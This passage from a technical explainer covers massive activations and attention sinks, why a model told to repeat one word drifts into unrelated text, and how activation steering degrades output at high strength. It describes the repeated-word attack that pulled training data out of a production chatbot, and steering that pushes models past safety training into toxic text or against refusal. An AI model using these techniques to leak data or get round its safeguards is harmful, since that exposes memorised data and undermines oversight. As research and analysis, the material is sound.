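If all the values that share a scale lie between −1 and 1, the rounding step is about 0.016. Adding a single massive activation of 1,000 widens the step to about 8, so all the ordinary values round to the same number.

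Yu and colleagues tested 8-bit storage with a separate scale for each token's activations, which limits this problem to the few tokens that have massive activations. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose only from 7.51 to 8.70, and keeping one massive activation at full precision lowered it to 7.80. Some compression methods already protect super weights, though their developers did not design them specifically for this. AWQ, for example, multiplies Llama-7B's super weight by 12 before rounding. Compression can also cause subtler failures, such as stray foreign characters in the output of a low-precision DeepSeek model.

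### Models trained without massive activations or sinks

Removing massive activations from a trained model ruins it, but a model can learn to work without them from the start. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained models with an extra key and value in each attention head as an explicit bias, and these models did not develop massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

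| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation after each block, but before attention only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A function applied to each value separately instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

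Normalisation after each block prevents any block from adding a huge value to the residual stream. Models with this change predicted text as well as the standard one and still had sinks, so a sink does not require massive activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also found a strong sink in a model without large outliers. By contrast, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes sinks to the layer where massive activations begin. Both can be right, because sinks may result from massive activations in standard models and from something else in models with other designs.

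Very small heads nearly eliminated sinks but made predictions worse. A gate removes sinks with less harm to predictions. It is a learned multiplier that scales a head's output depending on the current hidden state, so a head with nothing to add can reduce its output directly and does not need a sink. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head such a gate, the gates eliminated sinks and massive activations with little effect on perplexity. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate also reduced both in Pythia-410M. According to the paper, all the positions that attend to a sink send their corrections through the same token during training, which helps massive activations grow. The gate weakens these corrections.

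In a pilot test on small models, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate only halved the largest hidden value, from 74.9 to 36.2, and reduced attention to sinks by just 17%, which was within the variation between training runs. The gated model still recalled information from the first quarter of a 768-token context 35.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the ungated one.

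*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that moderately weakening the sinks in a trained model improved performance, while removing them completely made it worse. That model's heads had learned to rely on a sink, whereas a model trained without sinks learns other ways to limit what its heads add.

Models trained without these outliers should at least break differently under compression, since no single value stretches the range that rounding has to cover. Some keep their performance under simple rounding that badly damages standard models. To find out whether removing a single weight can still make their text collapse, researchers would have to locate the most influential weights in a gated model, set them to zero one at a time, and check the output.

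## Asking a model to repeat one word: why it drifts into unrelated text

Repeating a phrase in a model's context usually makes the model more likely to produce it again, but a long enough run of a single token can have the opposite effect. A model told to repeat one word may do so several hundred times and then switch to unrelated text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) described this failure in the model then behind ChatGPT. The unrelated text was often nonsense, but it could include passages from the training data.

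Nasr and colleagues measured the switch in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that reported its token probabilities. After 250 copies of a one-token word, the probability of another copy fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand copies. They could not explain the difference, but they found a clue in the first-generation Llama-7B, which also drifts. As the copies accumulated, the final-layer attention queries at the repeated tokens became very similar to the query at the start marker, which did not happen in ordinary generated text. They suspected that the model behaves as if a new document were beginning and ignores everything before it.

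### How the network recognises a first token

Yona and colleagues traced the drift to the circuit that creates the first token's massive activations and attention sink. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a "sink neuron" in an early MLP responds to the mark by enlarging that token's hidden state.

Llama 2's embeddings don't contain position information, so the first layer has to identify the first token indirectly. The model uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This affects how much attention a token receives but leaves the value vectors unchanged. In the first layer's heads, a token's query is almost at right angles to its own key, so the heads tend to give more attention to other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to, so its attention output contains only its own value vector, while the output at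 later positions is a mixture of value vectors.

In Llama 2, neuron 912 in the first MLP perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. A single neuron already in the network is better evidence that the network uses this distinction than a separating plane found by researchers, because they can often find some plane that divides two groups of points in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

The first layer, however, detects any token that can attend only to itself or to identical tokens. In a text of one repeated token, every position meets this condition, because the average of identical value vectors is the same vector. The first layer then marks all the copies, and the sink neuron enlarges all their hidden states.

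### Why the instruction loses its influence

A real prompt also contains an instruction, and the first layer's heads prefer to attend to its tokens. But softmax gives every token some weight, so a large number of copies can outweigh a strong preference. Suppose that k instruction tokens each score d points higher than each of n copies. The instruction's total share of the attention is then

share = k × eᵈ / (k × eᵈ + n)

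With five instruction tokens and a lead of 3 points, each instruction token gets about 20 times as much attention as one copy.

| Copies | Attention on the instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

A larger lead only delays the decline. Each additional point multiplies the number of copies needed by about 2.7.

Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take any fixed prefix followed by n copies of a token. As n grows without limit, the hidden state at the last copy converges to the one that the model would compute for that token alone, with no prefix. After the first attention step, the distance between the two is at most

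distance ≤ 2 × r × k × e^δ / n

Here r is the length of the longest value vector, k is the number of prefix tokens, and δ limits how much the attention scores can differ. Doubling the number of copies halves this bound. The rest of the network is continuous, so a small enough difference at the start leads to a small difference at the end. The written proof follows only the last position through the later layers, but these layers also attend to early copies that have not yet converged. The result still holds because the early copies lose attention weight as the prefix does.

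The theorem builds on *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024), which showed that a transformer with finite numerical precision eventually cannot distinguish a long run of a token from the same run with one more copy. The paper also measured this collapse in Google's Gemma 7B. The later theorem identifies the state that the copies approach.

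The theorem concerns infinitely many copies, so Yona and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in prompts of realistic length. They gave Llama 2 a start marker, a short prefix and up to 500 copies of a token, and compared the first attention layer's output with its output for the token alone. The two outputs clearly converged within 500 copies for all four tokens they tried.

After the switch, the hidden state resembles the state at the beginning of a text that opens with the repeated word. The output looks random because almost anything could follow such an opening, and the instruction has little influence on what does. In one example, Llama-7B stopped repeating a word and began an essay about social change in the nineteenth-century United States, then fell into an ordinary repetition loop.

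The mechanism could also explain why longer words do not cause drift. When a two-token word is repeated, each position can attend to two different tokens, so the attention output remains a mixture no matter how long the run gets. The same would apply to the sentence-length loops in Pythia, which contain many different tokens.

### Testing the sink neurons

Measurements of the hidden states fit this mechanism. At the layer with the sink neurons, a repeated word's hidden state grew longer with more copies, until its length was close to the start marker's. Ordinary tokens from Shakespeare had much shorter hidden states.

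To test whether the sink neurons cause this increase, Yona and colleagues set them to zero in Llama 2 while it processed six different tokens, each repeated 1,200 times. The hidden states became much shorter at both the start marker and the repeated tokens. Similar tests on three other models gave the same result. The table gives the number of copies needed to create a sink in each model, with layers counted from zero.

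| Model | Copies needed | Layer | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

MLP neuron 7003 in Llama-7B also feeds the super weight, the weight whose removal makes that model collapse. The two studies examined different failures but identified the same component.

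The numbers of copies are only rough guides because the effect depends on the word. Three of the six tokens tested in Llama 2 ("Another", "bit" and "dust") did not form sinks when repeated, and the reason is unknown. The details of the first attention layer's behaviour were also specific to Llama 2, so the other models may detect first tokens somewhat differently.

### A correction and its side effects

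Setting the sink neurons to zero shows that they enlarge the hidden states, but not that the enlarged states cause the drift. Yona and colleagues addressed this with a correction that keeps the sink at the first token and prevents new ones. Their software records the sink neuron's value at the second token of the input, where the neuron is normally inactive, then writes that value at every later position in both the prompt and the generated text. The first token keeps its massive activations, which Llama 2 needs to work at all.

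In the paper's examples, the correction reduced the drift. The paper does not report how often the correction works across many words and prompts, so the evidence that sinks cause the drift is weaker than the evidence that the neurons cause the sinks. To measure side effects, the researchers used five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points.

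| Test | Llama-7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The two Llama models were almost unaffected, apart from Llama-7B's drop on TruthfulQA. Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, which suggests that the correction does make it slightly worse. The correction also does not remove the underlying weakness. The copies of the repeated word presumably still become nearly indistinguishable, so a corrected model would still have trouble keeping track of how many it has written.

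The least tested step is how an enlarged hidden state leads to a different next word. The massive activations may obscure the word's identity. Normalisation shrinks everything else in the vector towards zero, so a copying head that attends to the repeated tokens would receive little information about which word to copy.

### Other models and newer tests

If the confusion arises because identical tokens lack a distinct position signal, a model that adds position to the embedding should be less affected. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured the share of attention heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In ordinary text, this share was 92% in Llama 2 7B, 99% in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Mistral-7B. When the input was one token repeated, the share fell to zero in all three. In GPT2-XL, which adds a learned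 position vector to each embedding, it fell only from 77% to 62%.

The zeros appear because the copies divide the attention among themselves, not because the sinks disappeared. Gu and colleagues prove that, with rotary encoding, copies at the start of a text have exactly the same hidden state. Every copy has massive activations, so the first one no longer stands out. With no prefix, this happens from the second copy onwards, whereas after an instruction the copies take a long time to converge. The LessWrong post *the curious case of the bos token* did not observe the effect in the related model GPT-2 small, but did not specifically look for it.

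Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, as a first token must. The table shows the share of heads in which that token then became a sink.

| Model | Normal attention | Forced to attend only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74% |
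| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 51% |
| pythia-1b | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7% | 15% |

Forcing this in only three early layers produced at least 90% of the full effect, while forcing it in middle or late layers produced almost none. Changing the position signal in the first token's key did not substantially weaken the sink in any of the models. This supports the idea that the network detects an unmixed value vector, whatever its position.

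Kiya and colleagues then used sequences of 64 tokens that were either all identical or identical except for one. In Llama-3.2-3B, a uniform sequence had massive activations at every position. When the third token was different, they appeared only at the first two positions, even though the remaining 61 tokens were copies of the first. This fits the earlier finding that a prefix loses its influence only after hundreds or thousands of copies. Llama 2 7B and Qwen2-7B behaved similarly.

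*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) extends the result to the more recent Qwen3-4B. The sink token's hidden state and value vector have unusually low variance in ordinary text, and with repeated tokens, every position showed the same low variance. This also happened in BLOOM, which encodes position by adjusting attention scores according to distance, so the confusion is not specific to rotary encoding.

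Mistral and Pythia fit this explanation less well. Repeated tokens had a weaker effect in Mistral-7B-v0.3. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* attributes this to training with a sliding attention window, because the first token soon falls outside the window. Mistral therefore relies on the start marker. Removing the marker reduced its sink rate from 87% to 2%, compared with a drop from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B. In pythia-1b, repeated tokens hardly created a sink at the first position. Yet Yona and colleagues saw the much larger Pythia-12b drift after only 50 copies. Either the larger model has a stronger version of the mechanism, or some drift has another cause.

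Extra sinks may also worsen the model's predictions well before any drift begins. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* repeated the first word-like token of ordinary passages up to eight times, without a start marker, and measured the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on the rest of each passage. The loss rose by 0.34 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 in Mistral. Mistral forms almost no sink without its start marker, so it serves as a rough control for the effect of the repeated text being unusual. The evidence is only suggestive, because the gap between Mistral and the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B is small.

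The closest tests of frontier models measure copying errors rather than drift into unrelated text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often fail to copy repetitive strings exactly. In one test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens to make a 1,000-token string, then altered some tokens at random. All three models in this test copied less accurately when more of the blocks remained intact.

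Wen and colleagues attribute these errors to a process like that of induction heads. In a repetitive string, many places match the current context, so the model can lose its place. Small models did much better with an encoding that gives each token a row and a column, because they could then copy by reading the same column in the row above. Drift is a different failure, because the model has almost stopped using the instruction rather than lost its place in the right string. The copying test does not show whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would drift after enough copies of a single word.

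## Steering a model too hard: what comes out as the strength grows

A long run of one repeated word can outweigh an instruction so much that the instruction barely affects the output. Steering can remove the prompt's influence more directly. For example, a developer who wants more cheerful answers can add a vector for joy to the model's hidden states and choose its strength. The answers become more cheerful at low strength, but at very high strength the model may write little except a few joyful words, whatever the user asked.

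### Building the vector

The usual steering method uses two sets of texts, one with the target property and one without it. The developer runs both through the model, records the hidden states at one layer, and subtracts the second set's average from the first's. Differences unrelated to the property tend to cancel out, leaving the steering vector v. As the model generates text, software adds αv to each hidden state at that layer, where α is the strength.

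In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) used a positive and a negative set, each with 500 texts of 300 tokens. For the positive set, a chat model defined a concept such as joy and wrote first-person sentences that expressed it. The negative set contained either texts about the opposite concept or texts that the model to be steered generated from an empty prompt.

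Strengths from different studies are not comparable, because the vectors have different lengths. A strength of 2 with a vector of length 10 moves the hidden state as far as a strength of 20 with a vector of length 1.

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues began with a simplified model that has one hidden state for each context, multiplies it directly by the output embeddings, and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Steering then changes each token's logit at a constant rate, which equals the token's log-odds:

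M(token) = average log probability after positive contexts − average log probability after negative contexts

If "laughter" has a probability of 0.02 after every joyful context and 0.001 after every other one, its log-odds are log 20, or about 3. A word that is equally likely in both has log-odds of zero. The steered probability is proportional to

p(token) × e^(α × M(token))

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and steering raises them by 0.5, 1 and 1.2 per unit of strength.

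| Strength α | Token with slope 0.5 | Token with slope 1 | Token with slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

All three logits rise with the steering strength, but the probabilities must sum to one, so a token's probability grows only while its logit's slope exceeds the average slope, weighted by the current probabilities. That average starts at 0.69, below the middle token's slope of 1, so the middle token gains at first. As probability moves to the tokens with steeper slopes, the average rises, and the middle token starts to decline when the average passes 1, at a strength of about 4.2. The last token keeps gaining because the average can never exceed its slope of 1.2. With a negative strength, the order reverses and the first token eventually gets most of the probability.

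The general theorem has the same pattern. As the steering strength grows, every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except for the tokens with the highest and lowest log-odds. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak later than the others, so in a middle range of strengths many words for the concept are likely and the text can still vary. At higher strengths, the probability concentrates on the token or tokens with the highest log-odds.

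The theory also gives the cost of weak steering. Near zero, the model's loss on ordinary text rises with the square of the strength:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × average variance of the log-odds × α²

Halving the steering strength α cuts the increase in loss to a quarter. The increase has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss, where a small step in any direction changes the loss very little.

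These results depend on strong simplifications. Each concept has a separate set of words, each context contains only one concept, and the model has no later layers that could respond to the steering.

### How the context drops out

For real transformers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a result about very large strengths, their Proposition 4.1. If the software adds αv at some layer, the final hidden state is

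h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) stands for everything that the later blocks add. Each block normalises its input before using it, so there is a ceiling on what it can add, however large α becomes. There is no ceiling on αv. It eventually makes up nearly all of the sum, and the last normalisation scales the result back to a fixed length. As α grows, the logits approach

(output embeddings) × (normalised v)

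For large negative strengths they approach the same expression with −v. The prompt appears in neither.

Suppose the hidden state without the steering term has a length of 100 and is at right angles to v, which has a length of 10. At a strength of 10, the part that doesn't come from steering is 71% as long as the whole normalised vector. At 100 it is 10% as long, and at 1,000 it is 1%. A massive activation makes the first token's hidden state nearly constant in the same way, but heavy steering does this at every position, including the one that determines the next token.

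If the software also steers each new token, each token's score stays practically the same from step to step. Greedy decoding then picks the same token every time, and that token is an attractor in the strict sense because any text leads to it. This loop doesn't depend on copying, so hiding the earlier copies should not stop it, although that ended most loops in *LoopGuard*. Sampling would draw from practically the same distribution at every step, producing word salad on a single theme.

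Normalisation also prevents the endless concentration of probability found in the simplified theory. As the strength grows, the logits settle at finite values, so the leading token's probability need not approach 1, and the loss on ordinary text levels off.

In the limit, the model can only loop on a single token. For a whole sentence to repeat under greedy decoding, the hidden state has to change from word to word, so the context must still have some influence. Sentence loops at moderate strength may therefore rely on the same copying heads as the loops in Pythia. A steering vector can also promote repetition in general rather than a particular word. The repetition features in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models* did this when researchers manually increased their activations.

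### Tests on eleven models

The researchers tested these predictions with 12 concepts on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The others included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, and versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 3. When they steered middle layers, the probabilities of most tokens they tracked rose and then fell as predicted, while a few kept rising. They also looked at the ten most probable tokens at a strength of 200, far beyond any useful setting.

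| Steered concept | Some of the leading tokens at strength 200 |
|---|---|
| joy | happiness, ecstatic, laughter |
| math | algebra, geometric, Pythagorean |
| medical | cardiovascular, clinical, patients |
| coding | software, automated, widget |
| lying | absurd, thieves, truth |

At a strength of −200, the top tokens were unrelated to the concept. This is expected when the negative set is general text from an empty prompt, because the reversed vector, −v, has no particular theme. As predicted, the loss on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero strength, rose in both directions, and levelled off at the extremes.

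Two findings limit the simple theory. First, when early layers were steered, the tokens that took over were less often related to the concept. One likely reason is that many later blocks still process the vector, and at finite strength their additions remain large enough to matter. Second, the theory predicts that the tokens with the most extreme log-odds will take over. This was generally not true at middle layers and held only at the final layer, where the real network is most like the simplified one.

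For each strength, the researchers also sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts, and a second model judged whether the concept was present. The share of completions judged to contain the concept usually rose along an S-shaped curve, though it sometimes dipped on the way up because a hyphen or full stop had become the most probable token. The judge counted any related word, even in nonsensical text, so an endless loop of "happiness" would count as complete success. This measure therefore cannot show where steering stops being useful.

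### From invented facts to loops

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, studied that point in a practical task. They had 13 models summarise chats, news stories and scientific papers. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. They built each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts and steered topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity at strengths from −5 to 5.

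Quality fell in all the models beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction. The models typically first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that the source did not mention, then repeated words associated with the vector at higher strengths. Larger models stayed coherent at higher strengths than smaller ones did.

Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B wrote a normal summary of an article about rising energy bills in Britain. The table describes its output for the same article as the strength of a toxicity vector increases.

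| Strength | Output |
|---|---|
| −5 | "and" over and over, with an occasional "thoughtful" or "warm" |
| −1.5 | rambling praise for "the positive" and "the supportive" aspects of family life |
| 0 | an ordinary summary |
| 1.5 | garbled figures, crude remarks and "The article is a joke", twice |
| 5 | one swear word over and over |

The two extremes come from the same model, layer and article, and differ only in the sign of the vector. This is good evidence that the vector determines what the text degenerates into. The "and" loop also shows that the favoured token need not carry the intended meaning. Perhaps the polite training texts often joined pleasant adjectives with "and", which would make the word part of the direction.

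Steering towards toxicity damaged the text at lower strengths than steering sentiment did. In Llama 3 8B, summary quality dropped sharply once the toxicity vector's strength exceeded 1, but stayed level up to 1.5 with the sentiment vector. Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which suppresses toxic text until the steering is strong enough to disrupt the model's ability to write. Another possible reason is that toxic examples share a few swear words, so their vector may strongly favor a handful of tokens. Steering a model without safety training would help distinguish these explanations.

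### Loops and cut-off answers

Steering can also make an answer stop too early. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a common steering method and vectors for seven behaviours relevant to alignment. It divides the failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse. Under some conditions, the failures began abruptly. How easily they occurred depended on the behaviour and on whether the vector was added or subtracted, so strength alone does not predict them.

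Definitions of repetition loops and truncation vary. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a study of steered agents, counts an output as a repetition loop when a sentence or phrase appears at least three times almost word for word, and as a truncation when it breaks off mid-sentence and no later step completes a sentence.

Proposition 4.1 suggests how stopping early and repeating one word endlessly could have the same cause. Models end an answer by choosing an end marker, which has an output embedding like any other token. If a steering vector raises the marker's score above the rest, the answer stops, possibly mid-sentence. If it raises an ordinary word's score above the rest instead, the word repeats and the answer never ends. Researchers could test this by computing the marker's score from the vector before they steer.

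*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in answers that failed to end. In 12 of 288 sets of matched answers, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, seven with steering against refusal and five with steering towards hallucination. Steering in the opposite directions produced none, though 12 cases are too few to rank behaviours. The theory allows for such differences because v and −v lead to separate sets of tokens, and one set may take over at a lower strength than the other.

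Counts of collapsed answers also depend on the detector. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared a detector for adjacent repeated words with a vocabulary measure, the share of distinct words relative to unsteered text. At one strongly negative setting, the detector flagged 30.6% of outputs, although the vocabulary measure was almost normal at 0.95. At a positive setting, the detector flagged none, but the vocabulary measure fell to 0.35 because the outputs were grammatical but repeated the same phrases. Multiple-choice tests can't replace checks on the written output. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, hardly changed while its written answers became less coherent.

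### Language directions and fragile final layers

The effect of steering also depends on the layer where the vector is added. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) maps this for vectors that switch a model's output language. The study covers Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) and includes 1.26 million generated texts.

Srivastav recorded hidden states for 20,000 pairs of translated sentences to find the direction at each layer. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gave 150 candidates. Srivastav kept the one that best separated the two languages. A strength of 1 moves a hidden state by the average distance between the languages along that direction.

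| Model | Switch | Layers where steering works best |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B | English to Chinese | 17–23 |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Spanish to English | 12–17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English to Chinese | 4–6 and 11–16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English to Spanish | 4–10 and 14–16 |

In Qwen, switching from English to Chinese was difficult in the early layers, with a distinct bottleneck at layer 12. Switching from Chinese to English was easier and had no such bottleneck. Steering toward Chinese at layer 17 with a strength of 3 produced fluent text with little repetition, and 94.9% of the characters were Chinese.

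A strong push towards Chinese does not reduce the output to a single Chinese word, and the theory offers an explanation. If a vector raises the logits of thousands of Chinese tokens by similar amounts, their probabilities relative to one another stay roughly the same, so the context can still affect which of them the model produces. A narrower vector raises a few tokens far above the rest, and the context then has little effect on the output.

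The final layer is an exception. Srivastav reports that steering there collapses into repetition in both models. But the collapse depends on strength. One of the best settings for Qwen was layer 24, its final layer, at a strength of only 0.5, which produced 98.1% Chinese characters and no more repetition than at layer 17. A vector added at layer 17 passes through seven more blocks, which can alter its effect. After layer 24, only the final normalisation remains before the output embeddings convert the result into token scores, so even small differences between the tokens' slopes take full effect.

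By contrast, subtracting the language component at the final layer made Qwen respond to Chinese prompts mostly in English. The share of Chinese characters in its output fell from 89.0% to 17.6%. Language features also contribute to foreign characters that appear without steering.

### Vector, layer or model

The most direct evidence that the degenerate output reflects the steering vector comes from *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steered models towards writing analogies. Above a strength of 2, the output often became "Imagine imagine imagine". The steering vector overlapped with the output embedding of "Imagine", a common way to open an analogy. Subtracting the overlapping part reduced collapses into "Imagine" by 75% to 92%, and the model still wrote analogies.

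The subtraction shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%, but the part it removed had 14% to 31% of the vector's original length, enough to matter at high strength. The percentages differ because lengths at right angles combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. For example, a vector of length 10 with a component of 3 along the direction of "Imagine" still has a length of about 9.5 after losing that component.

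Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of the same length shows whether its direction matters or only its size. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B and a strength of 5, Srivastav's language vector made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, while random vectors of the same length made 2.7% Chinese. The difference was smaller in the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, where random vectors also changed the language to some extent.

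*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) tested an anger vector on GPT-2-XL. A random vector of the same length did not visibly change the kind of text the model wrote, but one ten times longer did. Even at equal length, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, so random vectors do affect the model, but not in any consistent direction.

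*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation falls in directions that do not affect the output. The rest changes the scores of many unrelated tokens in ways that largely cancel out. The estimate is based on the network's response to small changes, so it does not cover very strong steering. Proposition 4.1 applies to any nonzero vector, so a long enough random vector would also displace the context, but the token it favoured would be arbitrary.

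The direction of a move also affects whether a model recovers. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 72 altered inputs that had made a model fail and moved the hidden state halfway back towards its value for the original input. The model recovered in 51.4% of cases, compared with 2.8% for random moves of the same length.

Models also differ in how much steering they tolerate. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), Mistral 7B produced usable text at every strength tested between −2.5 and 2.5 but failed completely at −6. Llama and Mistral both failed at extreme positive strengths, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini remained usable over a wider range. When *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) steered every layer at once, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's text collapsed or its perplexity rose by thousands, while Aya-Expanse-8B was almost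 unaffected. Dividing the strength by the square root of the number of layers made the steering mildly helpful for Llama instead of harmful.

These experiments suggest that the vector mostly determines what the model repeats, while the layer and the model determine how strong the push must be. The second part is less certain, because the same nominal strength is a larger relative push in a model whose hidden states have smaller norms. Srivastav also recorded the size of each change relative to the norm of the hidden state. Comparing models on that scale would show whether Mistral is more fragile or just received a larger push.

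### Keeping the hidden state in its usual range

Steering at a fixed strength adds the full vector at each token, regardless of the current hidden state. Later tokens attend to text written under steering, so their hidden states may already lean in the desired direction before the vector is added. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, attribute collapse in long texts to these repeated additions, which can accumulate until the hidden state is unlike any the model normally produces.

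Their method chooses a new strength for every token and layer. They first collect hidden states from prompts where the model shows the desired behaviour, then measure how far a new state lies from the average of those states, relative to how much they vary in each direction. The limit is the distance that contains 95% of the collected states. The method applies the largest strength that keeps the steered state within this limit. If no strength does, it applies the one that brings the state closest to the limit.

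In one dimension, suppose the desired states average 4 and steering must leave each state within 2 of that average. A state at 0 can then move up by at most 6, a state at 5 can move up by at most 1, and a state already at 7 moves back by 1. The push therefore shrinks as the text starts to show the desired behaviour.

Vogels and colleagues compared this with fixed strengths and with MERA, an earlier adaptive method. The table shows results from a test that changed how models respond to requests they might refuse. A positive success score is the share of wrong responses that steering corrected, and a negative score is the share of right responses that it made wrong.

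| Method | Gemma-2-2B success | Gemma-2-2B perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B success | Llama-3.1-8B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.92 | 7.85 | 0.86 | 5.39 |
| Fixed strength 1 | 0.93 | 6.86 | 0.75 | 5.00 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.69 | 8.15 | 0.66 | 5.99 |
| MERA | 0.01 | 18.10 | −1.00 | 27.53 |

Raising the fixed strength from 1 to 1.5 made both the steering and the text worse. MERA's output sometimes collapsed into fragments such as "Here" repeated in bold type. A fixed strength of 1 did about as well as the new method on Gemma in this test, but its average success over three tests was lower (0.41 against 0.49), and the gap was wider on Llama (0.33 against 0.64). The comparison included only two fixed strengths, and tuning the strength for each task might close some of the gap.

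MERA also adapts to each token, but it overshot on tasks other than spam filtering, so adaptation alone does not prevent overshooting. MERA moves the state to a set threshold, and it may have overshot because Vogels and colleagues had calibrated that threshold on a spam-filtering task.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a similar idea more successfully by deriving the target from the behaviour. They trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest responses, or compassionate from dismissive ones, and steered only tokens on the wrong side of its boundary. One version moves such a token's state to a value typical of the desired behaviour. The other reflects it across the boundary, so a state 3 units below ends up 3 units above, while one 0.2 below barely moves.

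Steering every token at a fixed strength made Llama-3.3-70B repeat itself heavily in conversations, both within a reply and from one reply to the next. The two selective versions caused much less repetition, still maintained honesty or compassion, and better preserved the model's general abilities.

Steering fewer tokens can help even without a classifier. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* reports that steering only the early tokens of an answer reduced collapse and kept the intended effect. This probably works because the first words set the tone, and the model can then continue from its own text with undisturbed hidden states. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) reports that steering all tokens in Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity from 23.0 to 48.6 and the repetition of three-word sequences from 0.01 to 0.12, while steering a fifth of the tokens raised them only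 to 27.2 and 0.03.

Other methods alter hidden states differently. In *Selective Steering* (2026), one method turned the answers to English prompts into strings of Chinese characters. A version that steered only selected layers and kept each hidden state at its original length stayed fluent. Lengthening a state makes later blocks' additions relatively smaller, so preserving its length lets those blocks keep their usual influence. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method for finding a change that reaches the target while disturbing other features as little as possible. It avoids directions in which hidden states are usually large, since a change there affects more of what the model represents.

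Gentler steering usually gives less control. Braun and colleagues switched steering off whenever the hidden state was already further along the vector than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to summaries but also weakened the intended effect. Combining a moderate strength with a prompt that asked for the same property was a better compromise. In Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with such a prompt shifted sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one. If the quadratic rule for weak steering applies at these strengths, the vector would do about a ninth as much damage at 0.5 as at 1.5.

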